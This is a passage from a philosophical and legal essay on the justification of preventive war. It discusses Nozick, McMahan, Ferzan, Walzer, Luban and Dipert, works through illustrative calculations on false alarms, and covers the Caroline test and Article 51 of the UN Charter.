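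Nozick's verdict on the second version depends on how we read his principle. He suggested that others might prohibit wrong decisions as well as the acts that carry them out, and your enemy has made a wrong decision. But Nozick also wrote that what matters is whether the push towards wrong is out of the agent's control, and your enemy has not yet done anything to carry out his intention. If you could not stop him until his last chance to turn back, he would already be beside your bed and you would no longer be able to move.

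McMahan's argument concerns responsibility for imposing a risk of *unjust* attack, through a present offence, a plan or a wrongful intention. If a growing neighbour, Y, is arming because it is afraid of X, it has done nothing of the kind, even though its leaders know that building up their army makes war more likely and so may seem responsible for the increased risk to X. X may still be in more danger from Y than you are from an enemy who has sworn to kill you but is likely to fail.

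In practice, few states could rely on intention alone. McMahan remarks that the morality and law of preventive defence would be very different if we had an "intentionometer", a device that infallibly detected people's intentions and measured their strength. A government's intentions are even harder to detect than an individual's because governments contain many powerful people with conflicting aims. If one minister wants a war and the others are determined to prevent it, it is doubtful that the state intends anything.

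### Whether imminence marks the start of aggression

Ferzan rejects McMahan's last step. She thinks self-defence is a response to aggression, and that aggression requires an act. In her view, imminence is the *actus reus* of aggression. Lawyers use this term for the conduct that makes up a crime, as distinct from the state of mind behind it. She argues that those who treat imminence as merely a sign that force is necessary have looked only at what the defender needs.

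Ferzan illustrates this with the English case of *Dudley and Stephens* (1884). Four men had been adrift in a lifeboat for twenty days with almost nothing to eat, and some of them killed and ate the cabin boy, Richard Parker. The court refused to accept necessity as a defence to murder. Ferzan imagines instead that Parker had lunged at Dudley with a knife, in which case Dudley could certainly have killed him in self-defence. Killing Parker might be necessary for Dudley's survival in both cases, so necessity cannot explain why only the second killing is permissible. Ferzan calls the actual killing an act of self-preference.

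The same problem arises when people predict attacks. Ferzan supposes that there is a 30% chance A will try to kill B, and a 70% chance B can defend himself if he acts now. Later the chance of an attack will rise to 70%, and B's chance of success will fall to 30%. If B may act as early as effective defence requires, he may shoot A today, when A is more likely than not to leave him alone. Ferzan objects that this trades off A's life against B's regardless of whether A has done anything to deserve such treatment.

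Ferzan also does not think that a wicked intention is enough. It can be hard to distinguish from a passing wish, it may depend on conditions that never arise, and the person can always abandon it. McMahan would point out that a man aiming a gun can also change his mind. Ferzan accepts this, but she thinks an act like aiming the gun matters because it gives the victim a right to respond, regardless of what it shows about the future.

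Katz (1999), in *Preempting Oneself*, finds it odd that we may not stop an attack we know is coming just because it has not "officially" begun. *Self-Defense Without Imminence* quotes an example from the drafters of the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes. An assailant turns away to summon reinforcements, and his victim will have no hope once they arrive. The drafters would let the victim disable him before he leaves, although nobody is about to strike a blow.

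Ferzan discusses a harder case by the legal scholar Robert Schopp. Two hikers crossing a desert have almost run out of water. One has tried several times to kill the other, who now has a sprained ankle. As the attacker walks past the injured hiker, he holds up a box of rat poison and vows to fill his own canteen at the next water hole and then poison the remaining water. Ferzan agrees that the injured hiker may kill him immediately. She counts the attacker's threat, his earlier attempts and his ability to carry out the plan as aggression, and concedes that the imminence requirement is sometimes too restrictive.

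This concession suggests the best reply to Ferzan. If the man with the poison is already an aggressor, then aggression can begin well before an attack is imminent. We can accept her demand that the target must have done something without requiring that he be about to strike. A rule that required both necessity and responsibility for an unjust threat would protect the starving cabin boy but not a cabin boy with a knife. It would also permit force against the man with the diary, and against a state that has begun to carry out a plan of invasion. The reply does not settle the case of the enemy who has only formed an intention, where McMahan and Ferzan still disagree about whether a person can lose his protection without acting.

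Ferzan has since allowed that some measures may be taken earlier than lethal defence. Alexander and Ferzan, in *Danger*, argue that dangerous but responsible people can become liable to restrictions on their liberty, much as a culpable aggressor becomes liable to defensive force. A similar graduated approach to states might allow inspections or an embargo while bombing would still be wrong.

Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and Imminence*, permits some force against more distant threats but denies that it is self-defence. Suppose that a victim is almost certain to survive an attack if he shoots the attacker, and has a 99% chance if he uses a taser. Steinhoff thinks the victim may shoot, because an innocent person need not accept even a 1% risk for the sake of a culpable attacker. But the victim has this latitude only if the attack is under way or imminent. Force against a more distant threat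 falls under what German lawyers call a justifying defensive emergency. Such force is subject to stricter limits, and if it is lethal or extremely harmful, the people it is used against may fight back.

Steinhoff also distinguishes an imminent attack from imminent harm. If someone is about to fire a painless ray at you that will kill you in ten years, the attack is imminent even though your death is not. The same reasoning applies to the superdevice that Y is about to seal inside a mountain, which might destroy X ten years later. Y completes its attack tonight, when the device passes beyond anyone's control. If Y instead finishes its invulnerable arms factories tonight, it has not begun an attack. The imminence of the attack can therefore explain Nozick's contrast even when the two harms are equally distant. It less easily explains why X may strike a state that has announced an invasion for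 next year.

### Overriding the rights of the innocent

McMahan thinks it can sometimes be permissible to harm people who are not liable. If we may lock up the boy with the dangerous genes, it is because the need to protect others overrides his right to liberty. He still has that right, so we would owe him something we would not owe a convicted murderer. McMahan suggests we might have to go to great lengths to make his life as normal and happy as possible. The proportionality requirement would also be stricter. We could not kill the boy merely to be surer that he would never hurt anyone, although killing him might be proportionate if nothing else would work.

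Ferzan finds the same division in American law. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Company* (1910), a shipowner kept his vessel tied to a dock during a severe storm, and it damaged the dock. The court thought he had acted reasonably but made him pay for the damage. By contrast, a woman who shoots a man to stop him from killing her owes his family nothing. Ferzan adds that numbers matter in necessity cases in a way they do not in self-defence, since an innocent victim may kill any number of culpable attackers if she must.

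It therefore matters a great deal whether the 10,000 people who would die in a strike on Y's factories are liable. If they were all culpable attackers, X could kill them even to save far fewer of its own people. If they are innocent, X has to show that preventing 50,000 expected deaths is enough to override their rights. McMahan says that the consequences of not going to war would have to be disastrous, judged impartially, but he does not say what ratio of deaths prevented to deaths caused would be enough. X would presumably also have to rebuild what it had destroyed and support the families of the dead, though it could not compensate the dead themselves.

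Nozick faced the same issue within a single society when he discussed preventive restraint, meaning any restriction on someone to reduce the risk that he will violate others' rights. His examples include weekly reports to an official, curfews and gun control laws. The most severe is preventive detention, imprisoning someone because he is unusually likely to commit a crime.

Nozick could not simply say that preventive restraint is unjust because it stops people who might never do any harm. His own argument for the state relies on the dominant agency's ban on unreliable trials, which also stops some outsiders who would have punished only the guilty. He admitted that he did not know whether justice allows us to distinguish that ban from preventive restraint, but suggested that the further-decision test might help. Under this test, restraint may be legitimate for people we regard as mechanisms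 already set in motion, unable to make a future decision or perhaps to decide against doing wrong. It is illegitimate if the feared crime depends on a wrong decision that the person has not yet made.

Even where restraint is permissible, Nozick thought that those who impose it must compensate the restrained person for the disadvantages it causes him. Compensating people for detention would be extremely expensive. He imagined holding them in a fenced and guarded area with resort hotels and recreation, and thought the compensation would be more than sufficient if many people tried to get themselves sent there. A poor farming community could also restrain dangerous people, but its other members would have to give up enough to leave everyone about equally badly off.

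Nozick also considered whether the public should have to buy the dangerous person's consent. He rejected this partly because the person, as the only seller, could charge a monopolist's price. He saw compensation for disadvantages as the correct result of weighing the public's safety against the possibility that the person would never have harmed anyone.

This may not fit his earlier principle. If others may never restrain a person who has yet to decide on a crime, there is no permissible restraint for which to compensate him. The two positions are consistent if Nozick meant the resort for people who cannot choose, or as a fallback in case his distinction failed, and he does introduce the requirement with the words "even if". But in a footnote he left open whether the ban on restraining people who have not yet decided would hold even if the restrainers compensated them fully, leaving them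 as well off as they would have been at liberty. If it would not, the further-decision test forbids only restraint without full compensation, and X might claim a right to disable Y's factories as long as it paid for them. To keep his verdict on the growing neighbour, Nozick has to say that the ban holds even with full compensation.

The exception for mechanisms creates another problem when we apply it to states. Nozick described Y, the growing neighbour, as a country that might well attack, since "such is the behavior of nations". Someone who thinks that states attack whenever they are strong enough could treat Y as a mechanism already in motion and permit force against it. Nozick would have to reply that governments make choices, and that a high probability of attack does not show that they cannot choose peace. McMahan similarly stipulates that the boy is fully rational. On Nozick's principle,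 we could not detain a boy who was able to decide against killing, however likely he was to kill. McMahan thinks that we might be allowed to, though we would wrong him by doing so.

### Soldiers who know nothing of the plan

Even if Y's leaders have made themselves liable, X will seldom be able to attack only them. McMahan notes that leaders are usually hard to reach, and that killing them would weaken a useful convention against political assassination. X would mostly kill soldiers, who at the planning stage may not know that their government wants a war. McMahan compares them to the boy, since they are likely to take part in an unjust attack but have not intended one.

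Suppose Y's cabinet has secretly decided to invade X in three years, and X bombs a barracks to prevent it. The bombs kill 400 volunteers and 600 conscripts on two-year terms. The conscripts would all have gone home before the invasion, and McMahan finds it hard to see how they could be responsible now for an attack they would have had no part in. If their service lasted long enough for them to take part, they might bear some responsibility for having let the state conscript them, but McMahan thinks it would be very slight. In that case, only a grave danger could make killing them proportionate.

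The 400 volunteers are a harder case. McMahan denies that they are liable merely because they would obey an order to fight an unjust war. He considers that standard far too permissive, because nearly all soldiers have been disposed to obey such orders. Many civilians are too, as the psychologist Stanley Milgram found in the 1960s, when most of his subjects were willing to hurt an innocent person because someone in authority told them to. McMahan takes more seriously the argument that volunteers committed themselves in advance by enlisting. Once the cabinet starts to plan an unjust war, their enlistment contributes to the threat, even if they have not heard of the plan. But this argument does not make the volunteers of a growing neighbour liable to attack by X if their government has planned nothing.

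McMahan concludes that a preventive war could in principle be just, but that in practice it would almost always mean deliberately killing people who have little or no liability. This argument is weaker against a strike that destroys equipment while nobody is there. McMahan defends Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor partly because it had no innocent human targets.

His argument also complicates Nozick's verdict on the superdevice. Nozick treats Y as a single person who has made a decision, but a strike on the device would kill particular people. The leaders who ordered the countdown and the crew running it are responsible for the threat, but the residents of a nearby town are not, just as arms factory workers are not in the case where Y has not decided whether to attack. If the strike killed 100 of the crew and 9,900 residents, X could appeal to liability for only 1% of the deaths.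 It would have to justify the rest as it would deaths at the factories, by showing that it could expect to save enough lives to override the rights of innocent people.

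## What would follow if every state could act on its own estimate

McMahan judges preventive wars one at a time, by asking who in the rival state has become liable to attack. Other critics grant that a particular preventive war might be justified, but ask what would happen if every state followed the rule that permits it. Even if X's analysts are honest and well informed, a rule that lets X bomb its growing neighbour on their advice also lets the neighbour bomb X on the advice of its own analysts.

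### Fighting early to keep the balance of power

European governments once defended such a rule openly. They valued a balance of power, in which no state is strong enough to dominate the rest. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the US Defense Department, explains that a balance of power normally favours peace, because outsiders will join any war on the side of the likely loser. But if one state grows too large "by natural processes", the same logic may call for a preventive war against it, even though it has done nothing wrong.

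The standard example is the War of the Spanish Succession (1701–1714). The king of Spain had died childless and left his throne to a grandson of Louis XIV of France, and England, the Dutch Republic and Austria fought largely to stop France from adding Spain's power to its own. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, writing in the 1750s, defended force in such cases if the rival had shown signs of greed and ambition, was about to gain a great deal of power, and had refused to give guarantees about its future conduct. But he admitted that, in hindsight, the allies had been too suspicious of France.

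Grotius set a stricter test than Vattel. He denied that a state may go to war merely to weaken a neighbour whose growth might one day endanger it, and he required moral certainty about the neighbour's intentions as well as its power. A state with a bad reputation could meet Vattel's test by refusing to give guarantees, even if it had no plan to attack.

David Luban (2004), in *Preventive War*, reduces the case for fighting early to the claims that the state's security is worth defending and that it is better to fight now than later, when the same war would be larger and the odds worse. The second claim assumes that there will be a war, but if the chance of an attack is 5%, waiting usually means no war.

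The British statesman Edmund Burke thought that wars for the balance of power had been countless and had achieved very little. Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars*, shares Burke's worry and wonders whether anyone counted how many of the British soldiers sent to fight France came home. But he does not base his argument on such totals, because he doubts that anyone could work them out. We would have to compare the wars states fought with the wars they avoided, and we cannot run that experiment.

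Walzer's main objection to preventive war is that a state that starts one can always be accused of attacking soldiers who are doing nothing illegitimate. Soldiers who are ready to attack are already instruments of an aggressive intention, whereas the soldiers of a state that is merely growing may or may not be a distant danger. He therefore rejects any war that does not respond to the "willful acts of an adversary".

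### Walzer's standard of sufficient threat

Walzer allows a state to strike before an attack is imminent if it faces what he calls a "sufficient threat". The rival must have a manifest intent to injure and be preparing actively enough to make that intent a real danger. Waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, must also greatly magnify the risk.

Each part of Walzer's test tightens one of Vattel's conditions. Walzer requires current, particular signs of hostility rather than past greed and ambition, preparation for war rather than growth in power, and a danger that is getting worse now rather than a refusal to give guarantees about the future.

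Several things that alarm governments are not grounds for striking first. Political leaders often boast and rant without meaning to attack. An ordinary arms race is not a threat unless one side breaks a limit that both have accepted, formally or tacitly. Even a violent incident may be an attempt at restraint, or, as Walzer puts it, "an offer to quarrel within limits". Insults do not justify war. Alliances, mobilisations, troop movements and blockades are grounds for striking first in some circumstances but not in others.

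X's growing neighbour fails this test. It has a border dispute with X and a larger army every year, but it has not shown that it means to injure X, and it is not preparing a particular attack. It would fail even if tonight were X's last chance to act, because the danger of waiting is only one of the test's three parts.

Walzer's standard is still looser than imminence. Suppose that Y masses its regular army on the border, announces that it will aim to destroy X in any war, and then waits. X can match this force only by calling up reservists, whom it cannot keep in uniform for long. Y may be hoping to win concessions without fighting, so an attack may not be imminent or even planned. Walzer's standard nevertheless allows X to strike, because X will soon have to send its reservists home and leave itself open to attack. He reached a similar verdict on Israel's first strike in 1967, although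 he doubted that Egypt had meant to start the war.

Nozick's further-decision test seems to protect Y here, since its government has not decided to invade. Walzer would answer that Y is already harming X by threatening it, even if nobody has been physically injured. If so, Y's conduct is harmful before it makes any further decision, and Nozick could agree that X may respond. But he could still doubt that being threatened justifies force on the scale of a war.

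Walzer's rule is that states may use force against threats of war whenever failing to do so would "seriously risk their territorial integrity or political independence". Because states cannot call the police, he thinks they may act sooner than a citizen of a settled society could. He compares a threatened state to someone in the Wild West of American fiction whose enemy has announced that he will kill him and is hunting him down. He admits that "seriously" leaves much to judgement. Under his rule, estimates of risk therefore still matter, but only once the rival has shown hostile intent and begun to act on it.

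### Luban's case against a general permission

As Luban reads him, Walzer thinks that a state's right of self-determination covers its choices about weapons and alliances, so attacking it for those choices is a crime whatever the consequences. Luban objects that this assumes an answer to the question of what rights states have. He prefers to defend the prohibition on preventive war as a rule with good consequences. On his test, a rule about war is good if it would work well when most states followed it most of the time. States often ignore the rule now, but that is no objection to it, because they often ignore every other theory of just war too.

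Luban argues against letting a state make war on an emerging threat, and even conquer the rival, whenever fighting early would be more advantageous than waiting until an attack was imminent. Such a rule would have allowed either superpower to strike first in the Cold War if it had seen a favourable opening. Luban also cites Henry Kissinger's warning, made before the Iraq war, that a universal principle of prevention would give India and Pakistan a right to attack each other. Luban's own examples include North Korea and Japan, Ethiopia and Eritrea, and Israel and Syria.

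Luban concedes that many of these wars would still be wrong because they were unnecessary or disproportionate. But the careful version of the simple probability view already counts the harm to both sides and requires X to use the least harmful means, so its defender can say that she never endorsed a permission as loose as the one he describes.

Luban's other objections also apply to her view. Estimates of distant threats depend on judgements that reasonable people dispute, and people seldom judge rationally when the stakes are very high. Even the rival's leaders may not know what they will want in five years. Once the war has begun, nobody can find out whether the rival would have attacked. The permission also makes rivals more dangerous to each other, because each has to fear a strike based on calculations it cannot predict. Governments may also exaggerate threats in bad faith, but Luban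 gives this less weight because the other problems arise even when everyone is honest.

A critic may object that a permissive rule might reduce total killing if the wars that states postpone are larger than the ones they could have fought early. Luban replies that we have only history to go on. He thinks that states have mostly gone to war whenever they believed it was in their interest, which is close to how they would behave under a permissive rule, and that the result was the devastation of Europe in the twentieth century. This is good evidence against letting states fight whenever it suits them, but weaker evidence against a rule that allowed prevention only on careful estimates of the harm to everyone, because few of those governments followed such a rule.

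### An exception for rogue states

The British and French response to Hitler is the most familiar example used to argue against a complete ban on preventive war. Luban agrees that such a war against Germany might have been justified in 1935 or 1936, when Hitler had begun to rearm and sent troops into the Rhineland, which treaties required Germany to keep demilitarized. He thinks Germany differed from other growing powers because its leader had glorified violence throughout his career and put his words into practice.

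Luban therefore allows preventive war against *rogue states*. He identifies them by their militarism, an ideology that favours violence, a record of violence that fits the ideology, and a growing capacity to threaten other states. He argues that an attack by such a state can be imminent because it is probable enough, even if it is some way off. An attack with a probability above 80%, for example, might count as imminent.

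This looks like a return to the simple probability view with a high threshold, but Luban sees a difficulty. Suppose that the chance of an attack is 10% in any one year, and that the years are independent. The chance of at least one attack within *N* years is then

1 − 0.9^*N*

If a rival has a 10% chance of attacking each year, the chance that it attacks at some point passes 80% after a little more than 15 years. At 2% a year this would take about 80 years, and any fixed yearly risk above zero eventually reaches the same threshold. Luban thinks calling such attacks imminent would stretch the word beyond recognition. A rival with a 10% yearly chance of attacking probably does not intend to attack. The total mostly reflects the possibility that its intentions will change or that some accident will start a war.

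He concludes that we have to examine the history, policies and likely intentions behind the estimated probability that a rival will attack. Confirmed evidence that Saddam Hussein was seeking nuclear weapons to pass to terrorists would have been a good enough reason for preventive action, but the possibility that his successor might do so one day would not. Luban started from the consequences of general rules rather than Nozick's test, but he too gives less weight to a danger that depends on decisions nobody has made yet, because he thinks a rule that counted such dangers would permit too many wars.

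Luban adds further limits for the same reason. Only the rogue state's potential victims may attack it. If Iraq had been building weapons to use against Iran or Israel, those countries might have had a case for war, but the United States and Britain would not. The danger must also be an armed attack on a people's basic rights. If a threat to prosperity were enough, Luban thinks Japan could have justified its attack on Pearl Harbor, because the American navy could cut off the raw materials that Japan's economy depended on. The political scientist Dale Copeland, writing alongside Levy in *Preventive War*, similarly explains Japan's decision by its fear of decline and of losing access to resources.

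Terrorism is harder to fit into the rule. Luban would allow force against a state that was likely to give weapons of mass destruction to terrorists. But if failing to suppress terrorists or secure dangerous materials were enough to justify force, the United States could have invaded Russia, Pakistan or Saudi Arabia. And if deadly harm from any source counted, a state that knowingly emitted large amounts of greenhouse gases could become a target.

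Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention, and Predation*, reads Luban as largely defending the Bush administration's policy, which is hard to reconcile with the rule against third parties. But Shue's worry about the label "rogue state" applies to Luban too. A threat of preventive war is safest when it frightens only governments that are already determined to attack. If the list of targets is vague or keeps changing, other governments may fear they are on it, and some may become enemies as a result. Shue cites John Bolton, a senior American official, who said after the invasion of Iraq that the issue was Iraq's capability and pointed to the "coterie" of scientists Saddam had kept. Shue guesses that at least half the world's governments employ scientists who could build nuclear weapons.

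Luban's criteria are more demanding than Bolton's, but they are hard to apply even in the clearest case. Luban mentions that Winston Churchill, in a book published in 1937, still thought Hitler might turn out to be one of the great men whose lives had enriched history. If Churchill could misjudge Hitler after he remilitarised the Rhineland, governments will surely misjudge less obvious cases. Posner and Sykes (2005) are more hopeful about the exception. In *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum*, they use an economic model of the decision to use force against rogue states and argue that a wider right of self-defence may be proper under certain conditions.

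### How good the evidence must be

The philosopher Randall Dipert agrees that mistakes are the main danger of preventive war, but thinks a high standard of evidence can deal with it. In *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, Dipert (2006) imagines a state that knows, with the certainty of a mathematical proof, that it will suffer an unjust attack in two years. It has no other way to avoid the attack, and acting now would save many lives. Dipert thinks the state may act even though the attack is not imminent. On his account, imminence is a rule of thumb for people who make mistakes, because waiting usually gives us better information.

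Real states are never that certain, so Dipert asks for evidence that makes the attack "all but certain". The nation must face a substantial threat to its existence, the attack must be coming and unjustified, and waiting must seriously increase the danger. The government needs strong, objective grounds for believing each of these. It must also check how reliable the same kinds of source, such as satellite images, have been in the past. Dipert does not require, as Walzer does, that the other state be actively preparing to attack.

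Dipert thinks that modern governments will sometimes meet this standard. Before the telegraph, a government might go to war over a letter reporting an attack on a distant province, and the letter could have been forged. If evidence of that quality justified such wars, he argues, equally good evidence of a future attack would also justify a war. But the letter describes something that has already happened, while a satellite can only show what the rival possesses and where its forces are, not what its leaders will decide.

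The 2003 invasion of Iraq illustrates how a government could satisfy Dipert's standard and still be wrong. Dipert believes it was highly rational to think that Iraq had chemical weapons, though it had none. He is not convinced that such weapons would have been a grave enough threat to justify the war, and he thinks the evidence for nuclear and biological weapons almost certainly fell short.

Dipert also denies that a flat ban is the safer rule. If a state announced it would never strike first, an enemy could build up its weapons without fear of being struck until the day it attacked. This is a fair objection to a rule that forbids even preemptive strikes, but a weaker one to Walzer and Luban, who both allow a state to act before the last moment.

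Dipert tested the claim that permitting prevention leads to more war by running computer simulations in which two players met repeatedly and chose each time whether to attack. The basic strategy was tit-for-tat, in which a player copies its opponent's last move, with some unprovoked attacks and unilateral ceasefires added for realism. Players using a preventive strategy did the same, but also struck first in 10% to 90% of the cases where the opponent was about to attack. Dipert set their rate of mistakes between 1% and 20%.

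The preventive strategies often did better than tit-for-tat, and with some settings they reduced total destruction. Once mistaken strikes rose much above 10%, total destruction increased, although the player who struck first might still do better than its opponent. Dipert cautions that the 10% limit depended heavily on the payoffs, but he takes it as a hint that a state should be about 90% accurate before it starts a preventive war.

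In the simulations, preventive strikes can reduce destruction if the players predict attacks well. This is not evidence that states predict attacks well, because the program supplied the predictions and Dipert chose the error rates. It is also unclear whether the 10% is the share of strikes that are mistaken or the share of peaceful opponents that a player strikes. The two can differ greatly when few rivals are going to attack.

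Suppose there are 100 rising rivals, 5 of which would eventually attack. A warning system flags 80% of the attackers and 10% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attack | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Would never attack | 9.5 | 85.5 | 95 |
| Total | 13.5 | 86.5 | 100 |

The system classifies 89.5 of the 100 rivals correctly, or nearly 90%. But if states strike every rival it flags, about 70% of the strikes will hit states that would never have attacked. False alarms outnumber true ones because there are far more peaceful states than attackers. To cut the share of mistaken strikes to 10% while still catching 4 attackers, the system would have to wrongly flag no more than about 1 peaceful state in 200.

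If each strike killed 10,000 people and each attack would have killed a million, the strikes would kill 135,000 people and prevent 4 million deaths. But if more than about 29% of the strikes set off wars that killed a million people each, striking would cause more deaths than it prevented.

The results are much better if a larger share of the rivals are dangerous. Suppose X considers striking only 10 states with violent ideologies and records of aggression, and 5 of them would attack. The same system flags 4 attackers and, on average, half a peaceful state, so only about 11% of the strikes are mistaken. This is a reason to insist on signs of hostility before looking at the estimates, as Walzer and Luban do. This requirement helps only if states can recognise those signs, and Churchill's opinion of Hitler suggests that they sometimes cannot.

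Dipert would not allow a state to strike merely because this system had flagged a rival, since a 30% chance of attack is far from "all but certain". But his check on past reliability is hard to carry out. A government that invades can find out whether the rival had the weapons but, as Luban points out, never whether the rival would have used them, so it learns little about how well it predicts attacks.

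### Who should decide

The risk of a mistaken war grows with the number of states watching the same rival. If ten neighbours judge a peaceful state independently, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking that it will attack, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will make that mistake. If each may act on its own estimate, the most fearful neighbour decides whether there is a war.

In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane propose taking the decision away from individual states. They begin from the basic human rights of everyone, including people in the state that might be attacked. They argue that preventive war can be justified only within a rule-governed institution that protects vulnerable countries from unjustified attacks and avoids unacceptable risks from doing nothing. Their central demand is accountability,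 both for states that propose preventive force and for states that reject it, since blocking action against a real danger can also lead to many deaths.

Requiring a second assessment can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose two independent assessors, each as good as the warning system above, must both flag a rival before anyone may strike it. On average, both would flag 3.2 of the 5 attackers and fewer than 1 of the 95 peaceful states. The share of mistaken strikes would fall from 70% to about 23%, but the number of missed attackers would rise from 1 to 1.8. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because allied governments often share intelligence and so make the same errors.

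Dipert similarly treats the agreement of other states as evidence. He denies that a state needs the Security Council's approval, because its members would have to decide on moral grounds that do not depend on their own vote. But if a government cannot persuade many like-minded states, especially those with their own intelligence services, he takes this as strong evidence that its case is not good enough. He thought the support of Britain, Italy, Spain and Poland was probably sufficient in 2003, despite opposition from Germany, France and others. A government can pass this test fairly easily if it can choose which allies to count.

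An institution would make it harder for states to choose their own judges, but it would have to be able to act. Lango, in *Preventive Wars and Just War Principles*, considers whether preventive action authorised by the Security Council could satisfy just war principles, and notes that the United Nations Charter already gives the Council the task of identifying threats to peace. *The "Bush Doctrine"*, a law article on whether preventive war can be justified, dismisses the Council, pointing out that states have fought dozens or even hundreds of wars without its permission. This record is a reason not to rely on the Council as it stands, and Buchanan and Keohane's scheme would have the same problem if powerful states refused to accept its judgements.

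Even a reliable institution could not, by authorising a strike, make the workers in Y's factories liable to attack.

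## What law says and what states have done

In 1945, the United Nations Charter took away, on paper, individual states' power to decide on preventive war. A government that fears a distant attack must take its case to the Security Council, and it may use force without the Council's approval only in self-defence. Lawyers disagree about how early self-defence can begin, and they usually start from the Caroline affair, a nineteenth-century dispute over a steamboat.

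### The Caroline and the Charter

In December 1837, during a rebellion in Upper Canada, American sympathisers used the steamboat *Caroline* to carry volunteers and supplies to rebels on an island in the Niagara River. Canadian militiamen crossed to the American side at night, drove off the crew, set fire to the ship and sent it over Niagara Falls. An American named Amos Durfee died in the raid. Britain called the raid self-defence. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied in 1841 that Britain would have to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It would also have to show that the raiders had done nothing unreasonable or excessive.

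Britain accepted this standard but maintained that the raid had met it. Lawyers now call the standard the Caroline test and treat it as customary law, which binds states because they follow it and regard it as binding. The Nuremberg tribunal used Webster's words in 1946 when it rejected Germany's claim to have invaded Norway to forestall an Allied landing.

Hardly any strike could pass the test if we read it literally. The militiamen had to plan their raid, and a cabinet that orders an air attack has had a moment to deliberate. In practice, lawyers take the test to require that the expected attack be so close that no peaceful means of stopping it remains, and that the response be proportionate.

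Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. Article 51 preserves their "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has acted. A state that uses force in self-defence must report it to the Council immediately, so governments usually have to put their legal reasons in writing.

The strict reading of "if an armed attack occurs" allows a state to use force in self-defence only once an attack has begun. The lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell defends this reading in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*. Other lawyers rely on the word "inherent" to argue that the Charter preserved a right states already had, and that this right covered imminent attacks.

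The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has not settled the question. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* cites the Court's 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States as support for the strict reading. But the Court noted there that neither side had raised the issue of an imminent attack, and it gave no opinion on it.

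There is far less disagreement about preventive war. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), Terry Gill, a professor of military law, finds broad agreement that a state may act on clear evidence of an attack in the reasonably near future. Only a handful of states and experts would drop the requirement that the attack be near. According to Middle East Eye, the legal scholar Marko Milanovic reports that most international lawyers consider force against a more distant attack "legally untenable".

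On either reading of Article 51, the law differs from the simple probability view. If X has evidence that its growing neighbour is 50% likely to attack in five years, X has no legal right to strike, but it might have one if the neighbour were 50% likely to launch missiles tomorrow.

### Stretching imminence

Governments that want to strike earlier usually reinterpret the requirement of imminence rather than reject it. The Bush administration's 2002 strategy gave a reason for doing so, in a passage reprinted in Macmillan's *Reading the American Past*. Lawyers had tended to look for a visible mobilisation of armies, navies and air forces, but the administration argued that terrorists and rogue states would rely on weapons that they could hide, deliver covertly and use without warning.

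This is a good argument for accepting other signs of a coming attack, such as an intercepted order, when no army is massing. It does not show that a state may act without any such sign. Like McMahan, O'Hanlon and Rice (2002) objected in *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption* that the administration had stretched preemption to cover preventive war.

In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a more careful test of imminence for attacks by non-state groups, such as terrorists based abroad. Governments would consider all the circumstances, including how immediate the threat is, how likely an attack is, how large it would probably be, whether it belongs to a continuing pattern of attacks, and whether the victim will have another chance to stop it with less harm to others. Under this test, a government need not know where the attack will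 come or exactly what form it will take, but it must have a reasonable and objective basis for thinking it imminent.

Multiplying two of Bethlehem's factors, the probability of an attack and its scale, gives the expected harm. If officials may let one factor make up for another, a terrible enough attack could count as imminent even if it were unlikely and years away. Bethlehem limits this by requiring an objective basis, but he does not say how much weight each factor should get.

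Another argument is based on when the defender can still prevent an attack, rather than on how soon the attack would come. Suppose that X can stop a nuclear attack by Y only by bombing a laboratory this month, although Y would not launch the attack for years. On the "last window of opportunity" reading, X may act now because it could not stop the attack later. Gill describes a version for weapons of mass destruction that takes into account whether the rival has a record of hostility, whether it could attack in the foreseeable future, and whether any alternative to force remains.

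The Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, sets out a stricter version, in which the rival's leaders must have irrevocably committed themselves to attacking once they can, and the strike must be the last feasible chance to stop that attack. This is close to Nozick's further-decision test. Under that test, X could strike a superdevice that Y was about to seal inside a mountain, but not arms factories that Y was about to make invulnerable, because in the factory case Y has not decided to attack anyone.

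Without the requirement that the rival be committed to attacking, the argument permits much more. A government can then claim a last chance to stop a rival from *acquiring* a weapon, even though the rival may never decide to use it. The United States argued in a footnote to a legal statement of April 2026 that the last effective opportunity to prevent a nuclear attack by Iran or another "rogue regime" would come before the regime had a nuclear weapon (reprinted by the Jewish Virtual Library as *Operation Epic Fury and International Law*, 2026). That may well be true, but it is equally true of a hostile state that will never use its weapon.

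In 2004, the UN High-level Panel, a group of sixteen former heads of state, ministers and officials, considered the question for Secretary-General Kofi Annan. Its report, *A More Secure World*, accepted force against an imminent attack but rejected any widening of Article 51. The panel said that a state with good arguments and evidence for preventive action should put them to the Security Council. RFE/RL reported at the time that the panel had in mind threats that were urgent but not yet imminent, such as terrorists on the verge of acquiring weapons of mass destruction.

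If the Council refused, the panel reasoned, there would "by definition" be time for persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment, and the state could return to the military option later. A distant attack does leave time for diplomacy, but the chance to use force may disappear long before the attack comes, as in the case of the mountain. The panel's better reason was that allowing one state to act in this way would allow all states to do so, and it judged the danger to general order too great in a world full of perceived threats. This is the same worry Luban has about universal rules, but the panel presented it as a reading of the law.

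### Arming is lawful unless a state has agreed not to

A state breaks no law merely by growing stronger. In the Nicaragua case, the United States complained that the Nicaraguan government was building up an excessive army. The International Court of Justice replied that international law limits a state's armaments only where that state has accepted a limit, by treaty or otherwise, and that this holds for every state.

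The Court took a similar approach to nuclear weapons in its 1996 advisory opinion, declining to find that possessing them is in itself an unlawful threat of force. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* notes that the United States had told the Court that even a threat to use nuclear weapons might be lawful or unlawful, depending on the circumstances.

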